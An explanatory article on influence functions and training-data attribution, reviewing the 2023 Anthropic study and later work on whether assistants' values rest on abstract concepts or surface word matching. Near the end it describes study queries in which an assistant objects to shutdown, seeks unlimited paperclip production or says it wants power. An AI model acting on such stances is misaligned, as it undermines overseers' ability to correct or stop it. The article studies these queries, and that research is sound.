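# What training-data attribution shows about whether AI assistants' values generalize abstractly or by surface matching

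## What it means to trace an answer to its training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, where statisticians used it to find the data points that most affected a fitted model. Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

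Researchers hope to learn what lies behind an assistant's apparent values. When an assistant replies kindly or refuses to help with something cruel, the reply might rest on a general idea of other people's welfare, or on little more than training texts with similar sentences.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text such as books, web pages, forum threads and code. In post-training, developers train the model further on example replies and on people's preferences between replies, which turns it into an assistant. A kind reply could come from either stage. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) first applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, but they analyzed only pretrained models. By their own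 account, their results bear on how a model became able to give a reply during pretraining. The results don't explain why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another.

### Three accounts of a caring answer

Suppose a user writes that her father died on Tuesday, that her manager expects her back tomorrow, and that she needs a short email confirming she will come in. The assistant writes the email, then adds, "I'm so sorry about your father. You could ask for more time, and I can draft that message instead." This unrequested addition makes the reply a caring answer, meaning one that expresses concern for someone's welfare or declines to cause harm.

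The least flattering explanation is surface matching. Many messages of condolence contain "I'm so sorry about your father", and many pages of workplace advice contain "ask for more time", so the model may simply have produced wording that tends to follow wording like the user's. If so, the most influential training texts should share words or phrases with the exchange (lexical overlap), and their subject should hardly matter. A novel in which someone is "so sorry about your father's car" would be nearly as influential as a letter of condolence. Rewording the user's message should also change which texts are most influential.

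The model may instead be imitating a kind of character or a kind of text. Considerate colleagues, grief counselors, advice columnists and helpful fictional AIs all appear in pretraining data. A model could learn what such speakers say to the bereaved without learning why they say it. If this imitation account is right, the influential texts should be thematically related to the answer, sharing its subject or situation but little of its wording.

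On the most generous account, the model has learned a concept of other people's welfare that steers its replies in many settings. The concept would affect the email to the manager, and also how the model responds to a question about a dog in a hot car or a request for code that would expose patients' records. This is abstract generalization, in which a learned concept applies across wordings and situations. The influential texts should then include those by the counselors and the columnists, and also texts on very different subjects in which someone's welfare affects what people do, such as one about an engineer who delays the opening of a bridge because of a cracked weld.

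The imitation account and the concept account predict many of the same influential texts. Both predict that stories of bereavement and advice to grieving employees will influence the answer, even if they share no phrase with it. A list of such texts is therefore evidence against surface matching but does little to distinguish the other two accounts. Influence from texts about situations unlike the one in the request would favor the concept account, as would finding that the same texts influence caring answers to very different requests. Even that evidence is weak, because a model could imitate a character who is kind everywhere, and it is hard to see how it could do so reliably without some representation of what is good or bad for people. It is then more useful to ask how widely the behavior holds when the training data change, which a list of influential texts cannot settle alone.

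Grosse and colleagues describe a similar range of possibilities for how a model plays a role. At one end, the model stitches together surface forms from its training data. In the middle, it has learned how certain types of agents tend to behave in certain situations, but not why. At the far end, it simulates the agent in psychological detail or plans how to reach the agent's goals. They also note that a deep ability might draw on a great many examples, each contributing a little, so that no single text stands out in the ranking. Similarly, if a model learned a concept of welfare from millions of ordinary texts, its twenty most influential texts might look just like those of an imitator.

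Still, attribution can distinguish models that behave alike, at least in simple cases. Koh and Liang trained two image classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each, and then examined a clownfish picture that both classified correctly. The first classifier, a support vector machine, compared images pixel by pixel. Its influential training images were those closest to the test image in raw pixels, with fish mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful. The second, a neural network called Inception, had already learned visual features from a much larger collection. Its most helpful images shared the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of them were dogs. Pixel distance mattered much less. The support vector machine therefore got the right answer by superficial matching, while the neural network used something closer to the animal's features.

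### From a counterfactual to a formula

The influence of a training text on an answer is the estimated change in the answer's log-probability if the same training had included one more copy of the text. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer after a particular prompt. The prompt and answer together are called the query. An influence of 1 means that the extra copy would multiply the answer's probability by *e*, about 2.7.

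Retraining a large model once for every candidate text would take far too much compute, so the estimate has to come from the finished model. It requires both the gradient and the curvature.

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. The gradient of a log-probability is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Here, g_q is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and g_m is the gradient of the training text's log-probability. When g_q and g_m point in similar directions, a parameter change that makes the text more likely also tends to make the answer more likely.

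Curvature depends on the rest of the training data. The training loss is the negative log-probability of a text, averaged over all N training texts, so it is low when the model predicts those texts well. Ideally, training ends at the bottom of a valley in this loss. The curvature H, or Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the bottom in each direction.

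The formula follows from a balance of forces. An extra copy of the text pulls on the parameters with strength (1/N) g_m. They shift by some small amount Δ, until the slope of the valley pushes back equally hard. Near the bottom that push is HΔ. Setting HΔ equal to (1/N) g_m gives Δ = (1/N) H⁻¹ g_m, and the answer's log-probability changes by about g_q times Δ:

influence ≈ (1/N) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the model's parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many of those points, adding one text shifts the parameters only slightly in that direction.

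An invented model with two parameters shows how accounting for curvature can change which training text ranks higher. Suppose the first parameter governs stock phrases and the second governs replies to people in distress. The caring answer has gradient g_q = (1, 1), so it would gain equally from an increase in either. One training text shares a phrase with the answer and has gradient (3, 0). Another shares only its theme and has gradient (0, 1). The curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, or H = diag(10, 1). Leaving out the factor 1/N, which is the same for both texts, the plain dot products of the gradients are 3 for the phrase-sharing text and 1 for the theme-sharing text. Dividing by the curvature turns these into 3/10 = 0.3 and 1/1 = 1, so the theme-sharing text now ranks higher. The phrase-sharing text drops because many other texts already constrain the phrase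 parameter, and one more copy of the phrase barely changes it.

The curvature correction can also favor shared wording over shared theme. With H = diag(1, 10), the phrase-sharing text scores 3 and the thematic text scores 0.1, a larger lead than before. The mathematics does not tie steep directions to wording. *Steering by Influence* (2026) argues that the correction favors influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly, which is a reasonable expectation, but a broad disturbance need not be a shared phrase.

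In the one direct comparison by Grosse and colleagues, however, correcting for curvature removed noise and brought up texts that shared wording with the query. They ranked 100,000 training texts for a small model, with 810 million parameters, once by plain dot products and once with curvature. One query was a reply in which an assistant objects to being shut down. The top text by dot product was a rambling craft tutorial with no visible connection to the reply. The top text with curvature was a talk about Spartan warriors, which shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply and little else. For a factual query about measuring inflation, 10 of the top 50 texts by dot product contained a keyword from the query, compared with 36 with curvature.

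Influence also differs from resemblance. Koh and Liang showed this with a simple classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the curvature term, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. With the term included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because to the model they were very different from the test image. Influence depends on the size of the gradient too. Examples that the model predicts badly have larger gradients and so more influence. A text that it already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it will score low however well it fits the query.

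### Why the formula fits real networks badly

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, but neither is true of large neural networks. They have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data about equally well, so there is no single lowest point to shift. Along the flat directions between these settings, the curvature is zero and has no inverse. Developers also stop training early, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the curvature can even be negative in some directions, so the loss surface is no longer shaped like a valley.

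Koh and Liang checked their estimates against leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example, retrains the model and measures the change. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network (2,616 parameters) whose training had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86 on the 100 most influential examples, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

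Tests on larger networks were less encouraging. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining across a range of image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.95 for a small network to 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Accuracy also depended on the test image and, heavily, on details such as weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. In one tiny network, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. In another small network, the estimates were accurate for the most influential examples but much worse for the rest. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats the conclusion that the original formula performs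 poorly in practice.

Basu and colleagues noticed a complication in the ImageNet result. When they trained their model for two more passes over the full data, without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. So part of the disagreement may come from the retraining that was meant to provide the correct answer.

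### What the formula approximates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts and measured each:

- Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula describes a shift from where the finished model already is.
- In practice researchers add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature so that they can invert it, and this holds the parameters close to their old values.
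- If training had stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software that inverts the curvature does so only approximately.

The first three dominated in every neural network Bae and colleagues tried. The last two, which are the only real errors of calculation, were at least ten times smaller in most of them. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which they called the proximal Bregman response function.

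Here is what that quantity is. Start from the finished model, with parameters θˢ, converged or not. Add a text z_m with a small weight ε, and choose new parameters θ to minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ D( f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ) ) + ε L(z_m, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term is the loss on the added text, and minimizing it makes the model predict that text better. The other two terms limit how much the model changes. In the first, f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training example i, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. It equals the loss at the new outputs, minus the loss at the old outputs, minus the change that a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs would predict. For the usual language-model loss, minimizing this divergence amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions. The last term penalizes distance from the old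 parameters.

When ε = 0, the finished model exactly minimizes this objective, because both restraining terms are zero there. The earlier derivation therefore works and gives the same formula, with G + λI in place of H, where I is the identity matrix. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that treats the model's outputs as linear functions of its parameters. This curvature is never negative in any direction, so adding λI makes the matrix invertible.

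Damping looks like a technicality, but it can change a ranking. Taking H = diag(10, 1) from the two-parameter example as G, the scores are as follows:

| | Dot product | Curvature, no damping | λ = 0.55 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-sharing text | 3 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Theme-sharing text | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

When λ is above 3.5, the phrase-sharing text again ranks above the theme-sharing text, because heavy damping makes differences in curvature matter so little that the order is the same as with the plain dot product. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In this example that would be 0.55, and the theme-sharing text would still rank higher.

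The evidence for the reinterpretation is fairly strong, though it comes from small models. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change calculated in three other ways. Correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 with retraining from the finished model, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function. Agreement on the order of the examples varied more, at 0.52 for one network and between 0.76 and 0.99 for the rest, which matters for studies that look only at the top-ranked examples.

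The formula estimates how a finished model would change if it trained on one more copy of a text while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. Bae and colleagues argue that this is the right quantity to measure for many purposes, since it still identifies influential and mislabeled examples and excludes the unwanted effect of longer training. The case is more mixed for caring answers. If a story about a grieving employee raises the probability of the caring answer without sharing its words, then the finished model connects the two despite their different wording, and pure surface matching becomes hard to defend as an explanation. But the method can't show how that connection arose. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and any global rearrangement of a model's internal representations. If a concept of welfare formed that way partway through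 pretraining, the texts responsible could show little influence at the end.

Later theory gives the influence-function formula more support. Training is random, so the same data in a different order, or from a different starting point, yields a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how removing an example shifts the distribution of models that training might produce. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy, because one example shifts the distribution only slightly and detecting the shift takes many runs. The paper also derives influence functions without assuming a single optimum, although the derivation still requires training to settle into some local minimum and ignores directions in which the loss is flat.

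A more faithful alternative is to differentiate through the training run step by step, which does not require the model to have converged. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) computes influence exactly this way, and attributes the poor correlations of older methods partly to their having no guarantees outside simple models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that such methods tend to beat influence functions in experiments but need a lot of computation for language models. Even the local formula takes too much computation to use exactly at that scale, because the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so Grosse and colleagues had to use an approximation called EK-FAC.

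## The 2023 study of four models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models with reported influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues computed them for four of Anthropic's language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and compared the training texts behind the same answers. Many of the answers came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant, which ran on a larger model than any of the four. The study therefore shows which texts would make these smaller models more likely to give the larger model's answers. Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger model.

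Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, takes influential texts that share only a theme with the answer as a sign that the model has learned higher-level concepts. But imitation could also make such texts influential.

### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

The curvature matrix for the largest model would have tens of billions of rows and columns. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) replaces it with much smaller matrices that a computer can invert. The technique comes from research on faster training, and Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions.

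Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the models' multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the other parameters as fixed. In a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, these layers process the representation at each word separately, while attention layers carry information from one word to another. The researchers expected to miss some influence by leaving out the other parameters.

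They then treated the layers as independent, ignoring curvature entries that link weights in different layers. This breaks the matrix into one block per layer, but even one block is far too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

The next step uses the structure of the gradients. At a single word, the gradient for a weight is the activation *a* that enters the weight, multiplied by the gradient *s* at the output it feeds. The curvature is an average over products of such gradients. (For this purpose the gradients come from next words sampled from the model's own predictions, since that makes the average equal the Gauss–Newton Hessian.) The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages:

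G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of s sᵀ

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, A has 1 million entries and S has 16 million. Inverting A and S is enough to invert the whole block.

Splitting the average this way is exact only if activations and output gradients are unrelated. For example, a single weight's activation and output gradient might each be 2 on half of the texts and 0 on the rest. Each then has an average square of 2, so the approximation gives a curvature of 4. The true curvature is 8 if the two are nonzero on the same texts and 0 if they are never nonzero together.

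The eigenvalue correction reduces this error. The eigenvectors of A and S together define 4 million directions in which the layer's weights can move. Without the correction, the curvature estimate along each direction would be one eigenvalue of A times one eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one on real data. In language models, the gradients at different words of the same text are related. A and S ignore these relations, but the correction helps account for them by using gradients summed over the whole text.

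Finally, Grosse and colleagues added the damping λ to every corrected value. To apply the inverse, the program expresses the query's gradient in the new directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. Multiplying that result by a training text's gradient gives the text's influence. They ran short of memory for the 52-billion-parameter model, so they also split A and S into two blocks each. On the smallest model, this split only slightly lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC.

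### Checking the estimates and searching the training data

Grosse and colleagues compared their EK-FAC estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, the local counterfactual that influence functions approximate. They tested small networks trained on two regression datasets and three image datasets, and the 810-million-parameter language model on five queries. EK-FAC agreed with the counterfactual about as well as LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang had used, and both did better than plain dot products of gradients. LiSSA may need thousands of steps for every query, while EK-FAC does its heaviest computation once per model. Grosse recalled in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that the team at first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline.

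Grosse and colleagues ran the check on only the smallest of the four models, and even there they had to approximate the counterfactual by running many training steps. The check also tests whether the calculation is right, but not whether the local counterfactual describes how the model learned.

A second problem was computing the gradients of the training texts. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would be as expensive as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a simple search would repeat the work for every query. They first tried a keyword filter called TF-IDF, which scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. For each query, they computed influence only for the 10,000 highest-scoring texts. But a filter that selects for shared words will miss the texts that matter most for the question of abstraction,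 and Grosse said in the talk that this made the approach unworkable.

So the researchers scanned unfiltered text instead, computing each training text's gradient once and comparing it with many queries. The query gradients compressed well enough that about 50 fit in memory at once. To decide how much text to scan, they estimated how many random sequences would contain ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries this was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million. At 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sequence, 10 million sequences came to roughly 5 billion tokens. That is only a fraction of the corpus, so the scans probably missed more influential texts.

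### What changed with scale

The table describes one highly influential text for each of four queries in the smallest and largest models, with its estimated influence.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index" | Economics text naming the Consumer Price Index as the most common measure (0.122) | Study notes naming the same index (0.055) |
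| Word problem about how many clips Natalia sold in April and May | Legal document about clips in an elevator accident (0.411) | Explanation of the friendship paradox that adds up girls' friends (0.081) |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java (0.015) |
| Comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Blog post about a Grammy nomination for the band Nickelback (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |

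For the clips problem, the small model's text shares a word with the answer but has nothing to do with arithmetic. The large model's text works through a similar sum about different things. The comic account mentions Nickelback, and the small model's top 50 texts for it all contain keywords of that kind, while the large model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. This comparison is more persuasive than the others because it covers 50 texts per model.

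The inflation query shows no such change, as both models' texts contain the answer almost word for word. Grosse and colleagues report that for simple factual queries, the top 100 texts often include the needed information at every model size. This makes sense because a text that states a fact usually has to name the things the fact is about. The shift toward themes appeared where the answer involved a procedure, a genre or a role.

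Translating a query removes the wording it shares with training texts. Grosse and colleagues took two English queries, one about shutting down an assistant and one about what water is made of. For each model, they found the ten most influential English texts, then measured how much those texts influenced Korean and Turkish versions of the queries. This cross-language influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. In a talk, Grosse said it was as strong as the influence within English at 52 billion parameters.

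This is good evidence that the largest model's ranking does not depend on shared English words, but weaker evidence of how abstraction grows with model size. Each model was tested with its own ten top-ranked texts, and the smallest model's texts had mostly ranked high because they shared English phrases with the query, so they had little chance of influencing a Korean translation. A small model may also be poor at Korean and Turkish. If it can barely predict a Korean sentence, no English text will help much, however the model represents the meaning in English.

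### Which layers carried the themes

Because EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, a text's influence is the sum of separate contributions from each layer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, these contributions were spread nearly evenly across the layers when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 texts for each. But influence on memorized quotations and simple facts came mostly through the upper layers, while influence on mathematics, code and translation came mostly through the middle ones.

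Grosse and colleagues then ranked texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers, limiting this to the 10,000 texts with the highest total influence to save computation. For the inflation query, the top text for the upper third was an article about retail inflation and the Consumer Price Index in India, and the top text for the lower third was a summary of a monthly report on the American index. The top text for the middle third listed economic indicators, including consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending, but did not contain the phrase "Consumer Price Index". Results were similar for a query about an assistant's goals, where the top texts for the upper and lower thirds shared phrases with the query and those for the middle third shared its subject.

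The pattern fits a common view of these networks, in which the first layers process the specific input words, the last layers choose the output words, and the middle layers hold more general information. But the detailed comparison covers only two queries, and the clean separation comes from an assumption built into the approximation. In the 810-million-parameter model, mathematics and code showed no clear pattern by layer.

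The inflation example also shows that a more thematic text can be less useful for completing the sentence, because its list leaves out the answer. When a thematic text appears in the ranking, it means that the model connects two passages about similar matters, but the model may have got its answer elsewhere.

### How concentrated the influence was, and whether the models copied

If a model learned a reply from a single story or essay, that text should have a very high influence on the reply. Grosse and colleagues found no such text for typical assistant answers. For eight queries they plotted on the 52-billion-parameter model, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Even an influence of 1 would be small compared with how unlikely a model is to produce several particular sentences by chance, so the answers must have drawn on many texts.

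Some scores were higher in the smallest model. The Nickelback post scored 2.570, enough to make the comic answer thirteen times as likely, and a text that mostly repeated words such as "add" scored 1.089 for the clips problem.

The influence was still far from even. Among the highest-scoring texts, it roughly followed a power law: each time the threshold doubled, the number of texts above it fell by a constant factor, about six for the water query. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it ignores negative influences, which may cancel much of the positive total, and they suspect it understates the concentration.

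These percentages affect how much weight a list of top texts deserves. In a scan of 10 million sequences, the top 1% is 100,000 sequences. A researcher who reads the first 20 or 50 sees a tiny fraction of those, and for some queries most of the positive influence lies outside the top 1%. The lists show only the most influential sequences, and the rest might look different.

To test whether the method could detect copying, Grosse and colleagues ran six queries with famous passages that the assistant could recite, including the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. They searched without a keyword filter, and in every model, all of the top 100 texts contained nearly identical passages. They also looked for copying behind ordinary assistant answers, this time in keyword-filtered text, where copies should be easiest to find. They found no clear case in which the assistant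 had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph.

This control makes the result for the largest model more convincing. Its lists for parody and arithmetic contain little shared wording, and the quotations show that the method does detect shared wording in large models. The control also shows that the size of a score means little on its own. The top text for the Gettysburg Address had an influence of 0.452, but the top text for *Anna Karenina*, a book review that quotes the sentence exactly, had only 0.009. Another copy of a sentence has almost no effect on a model that has already memorized it. Low scores therefore rule out dependence on a single text, but the model may still have memorized something that appears in the corpus many times.

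### How good the evidence for abstraction is

Grosse and colleagues present the trend with scale as a qualitative observation. Except for the translated queries and some keyword counts, they judged by reading whether a text was related to a query and whether it shared the query's wording or its theme. They knew which model each text came from, and they chose which examples to print. For the clips problem, the table shows the largest model's second-ranked text, while the top-ranked text was a trigonometry exercise. For binary search, it shows the third-ranked text after filtering, although the two ranked above it were also computer code. The examples would show the same trend without these choices, but less vividly.

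Crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment or where the texts came from read the few most influential texts at each model size for seven queries. They summarized the texts, explained how each related to the query, and found most of them relevant. Using uninformed readers was a useful precaution, but the test is fairly weak because people who have to explain how two passages are related will usually find a connection. A stricter test would have mixed in random texts and asked the workers to pick out the influential ones.

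A bigger worry is how Grosse and colleagues treated "spurious" texts. When nearly all of a text's influence came from a few tokens, the text often looked irrelevant, and they usually left it out of the examples. Their rule uses the ratio between two ways of adding up the tokens' influence. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, about 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and about 0.58 if three do. They set aside any text above 0.67, which in practice means text whose influence sits on one or two tokens. But surface matching would produce such texts. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether these texts reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. If the largest model's rankings contained many of them, the printed examples would make that model look more abstract than it is.

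The small model's lists may also look worse than they should. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced facts in a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that rankings without any adjustment for gradient magnitude often brought up long, irrelevant texts, because such texts have large gradients and so score highly for many queries. Dividing each gradient by its magnitude removed many of these texts. One training step on a top-ranked text then raised the probability of the correct fact by an average of 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.35 without the adjustment. Grosse and colleagues made no such adjustment, so some of the repetitive texts at the top of the small model's lists may be noise. If so, the contrast between a small model that matches words and a large one that matches themes is partly an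 artifact.

Even a real change in the rankings could have a cause other than the larger model learning new concepts. A larger model predicts common phrases better, so texts that merely repeat a phrase have smaller gradients and drop down the list, and thematic texts move up. The smaller model might have represented the themes too, with the influence of shared phrases hiding them. The results for translation and parody make it unlikely that this fully explains the change, since the largest model's thematic texts were relevant in quite specific ways. On balance, the study gives good evidence that shared wording explains much less of the ranking at 52 billion parameters than at 810 million, and weaker evidence that the large model had acquired concepts that the small one lacked.

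### Whether data influences small and large models alike

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) seems at first to contradict this. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, such as Wikipedia alone or text selected to improve a particular skill, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Training sets that were good for small models were generally good for large ones. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much computation. This sometimes held even where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

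The two findings mostly do not conflict, because Khaddaj and colleagues measured how a whole training set changes a model's loss, while Grosse and colleagues asked which individual texts influenced one answer. Suppose training on advice columns makes both a small and a large model better at predicting kind replies. The small model might have learned stock phrases, and the large one how people respond to distress. Both losses would fall and would be highly correlated. The largest language model in the 2025 study is also smaller than the smallest one in the 2023 study.

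Khaddaj and colleagues also traced individual training examples, though only for image classifiers. Their results are in some tension with the idea that small networks generally match surfaces and large ones match concepts. For a given test picture, networks of very different sizes shared more of their most helpful training images than that idea would lead one to expect. Attribution scores from a network 1,000 times smaller also predicted the largest network's losses almost as well as its own scores did, with rank correlations of about 0.19 and 0.21. But a correlation of 0.21 means the scores capture little of what happens after retraining at any size, and sorting pictures into labeled categories may not require the kinds of abstraction that appear only in large language models.

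Another comparison suggests how both findings could hold for language. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The broad pattern of how much texts contribute at different stages of training was similar across most sizes, but the kinds of source that dominated the top contributors varied with size. Results for different sizes can therefore be similar overall but differ at the top of the ranking, which is the only part Grosse and colleagues read.

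### Tests on open models

Anthropic's four models are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiment on them. Several groups have used EK-FAC on open models, often for other purposes. *Usable XAI* (2024) applies it to models of up to 13 billion parameters fine-tuned on scientific abstracts and checks whether it retrieves the right abstract. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to pretraining data, which the 2023 study could not do, but in a model of only 3 billion parameters. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) supports its use of EK-FAC with retraining experiments. None of these papers repeats the 2023 study's central comparison, which used the same queries on models of several sizes and millions of candidate texts.

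*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reuses a query from the 2023 study to measure influences in Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Both EK-FAC and the paper's new method performed poorly, and much of the influence came from shared tokens. This is consistent with the 2023 trend, since the model is fairly small. But the search covered only 400 training texts, compared with at least 10 million in the 2023 study, so it may not have included any with the right theme. A more serious problem for EK-FAC is that repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

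In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for 100 prompts, both by EK-FAC influence and by BM25, a standard keyword score similar to the TF-IDF filter. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so word matching matters a great deal in a model of this size. Still, 89% of the most influential documents were not among the top keyword matches. Some of those may share a single striking phrase with the answer, as the Nickelback post did, since BM25 doesn't necessarily rank such documents highly.

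The overlap was only 1% when Anders and colleagues left out the curvature correction. This is consistent with the finding from the smallest Anthropic model that correcting for curvature brings up texts with shared wording. Anders and colleagues saw similar agreement in six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They did not test larger models, where the 2023 results suggest there would be less agreement.

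Even small models do more than match words when they learn grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to find the training sentences that most influenced 15 grammatical abilities, such as choosing "themselves" over "herself" after a plural subject. They set aside sentences that contained the construction being tested and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. These shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they met some or all of the construction's structural conditions at 4.7 times the random rate. When they retrained the models without these sentences, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

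A model less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's smallest can therefore generalize from structure, at least in an area that small models learn well. Part of the difference between the two results comes from what each study traced. Dai and colleagues traced the model's preference for a correct sentence over an incorrect one that differs by a word or so. The shared words largely cancel out, which removes much of the lexical influence. Grosse and colleagues traced the probability of a whole answer, to which every word contributes. Their small model might have looked less superficial if they had traced its preference for a kind reply over an unkind one in similar words. *Under the Influence* (2026), which covers small GPT-2 models, also suggests a trend with scale within grammar. It found more related structures for some constructions as scale increased, though with a single training run per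 setting.

Chang and colleagues offer the best numerical evidence on scale, using a different approximation of the curvature. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 160 billion tokens and traced 5,415 facts through 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each fact, they measured how high the first sentence stating it ranked. That sentence ranked higher in larger models and as training went on. Even for the largest model, keyword search found such sentences more reliably, but training on the sentences it found affected the model's answer less than half as much as training on those their method found.

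The influential texts for larger models were thus closer to what a person would consider relevant evidence. But relevant evidence for a fact usually contains the same names as the question, so relevance and shared wording increase together. The inflation query showed the same pattern. These results suggest that influential texts become more relevant with scale, but they don't show whether the texts also become more abstract.

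## Answers about shutdown, goals and harm in the 2023 study

Most of the 29 queries that Grosse and colleagues list involve facts, quotations, sums, code or translations, and none involves a user who needs comfort. Four come closer to an assistant's values. In one, the assistant refuses a bargain that would let it do slight harm. In the others, it objects to being shut down, plans to expand paperclip production without limit, or says it wants power. Only the refusal counts as a caring answer, but the other three are still useful because they show what sort of text can influence an apparent value, good or bad.

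### A refusal to trade harm for helpfulness

In the "trade" query, the user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the helpfulness module is offering a deal. The helpfulness module would give one reply that is very helpful but slightly harmful, and the harmlessness module could then make the next one very harmless but slightly unhelpful. The assistant calls this a terrible idea, arguing that such bargains encourage "a race to the bottom" and would set the modules against each other. It recommends firm constraints on harm instead and says no AI system should make such a deal.

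For the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues print a comment about parody and online misinformation, which has an influence of 0.681. Its only connection to the query is the phrase "a race to the bottom". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text explains how to design safe objectives for an AI agent and has an influence of 0.126. Its running example is a cleaning robot that scrapes a floor with a wire brush and later throws out an office plant because it has never seen one before.

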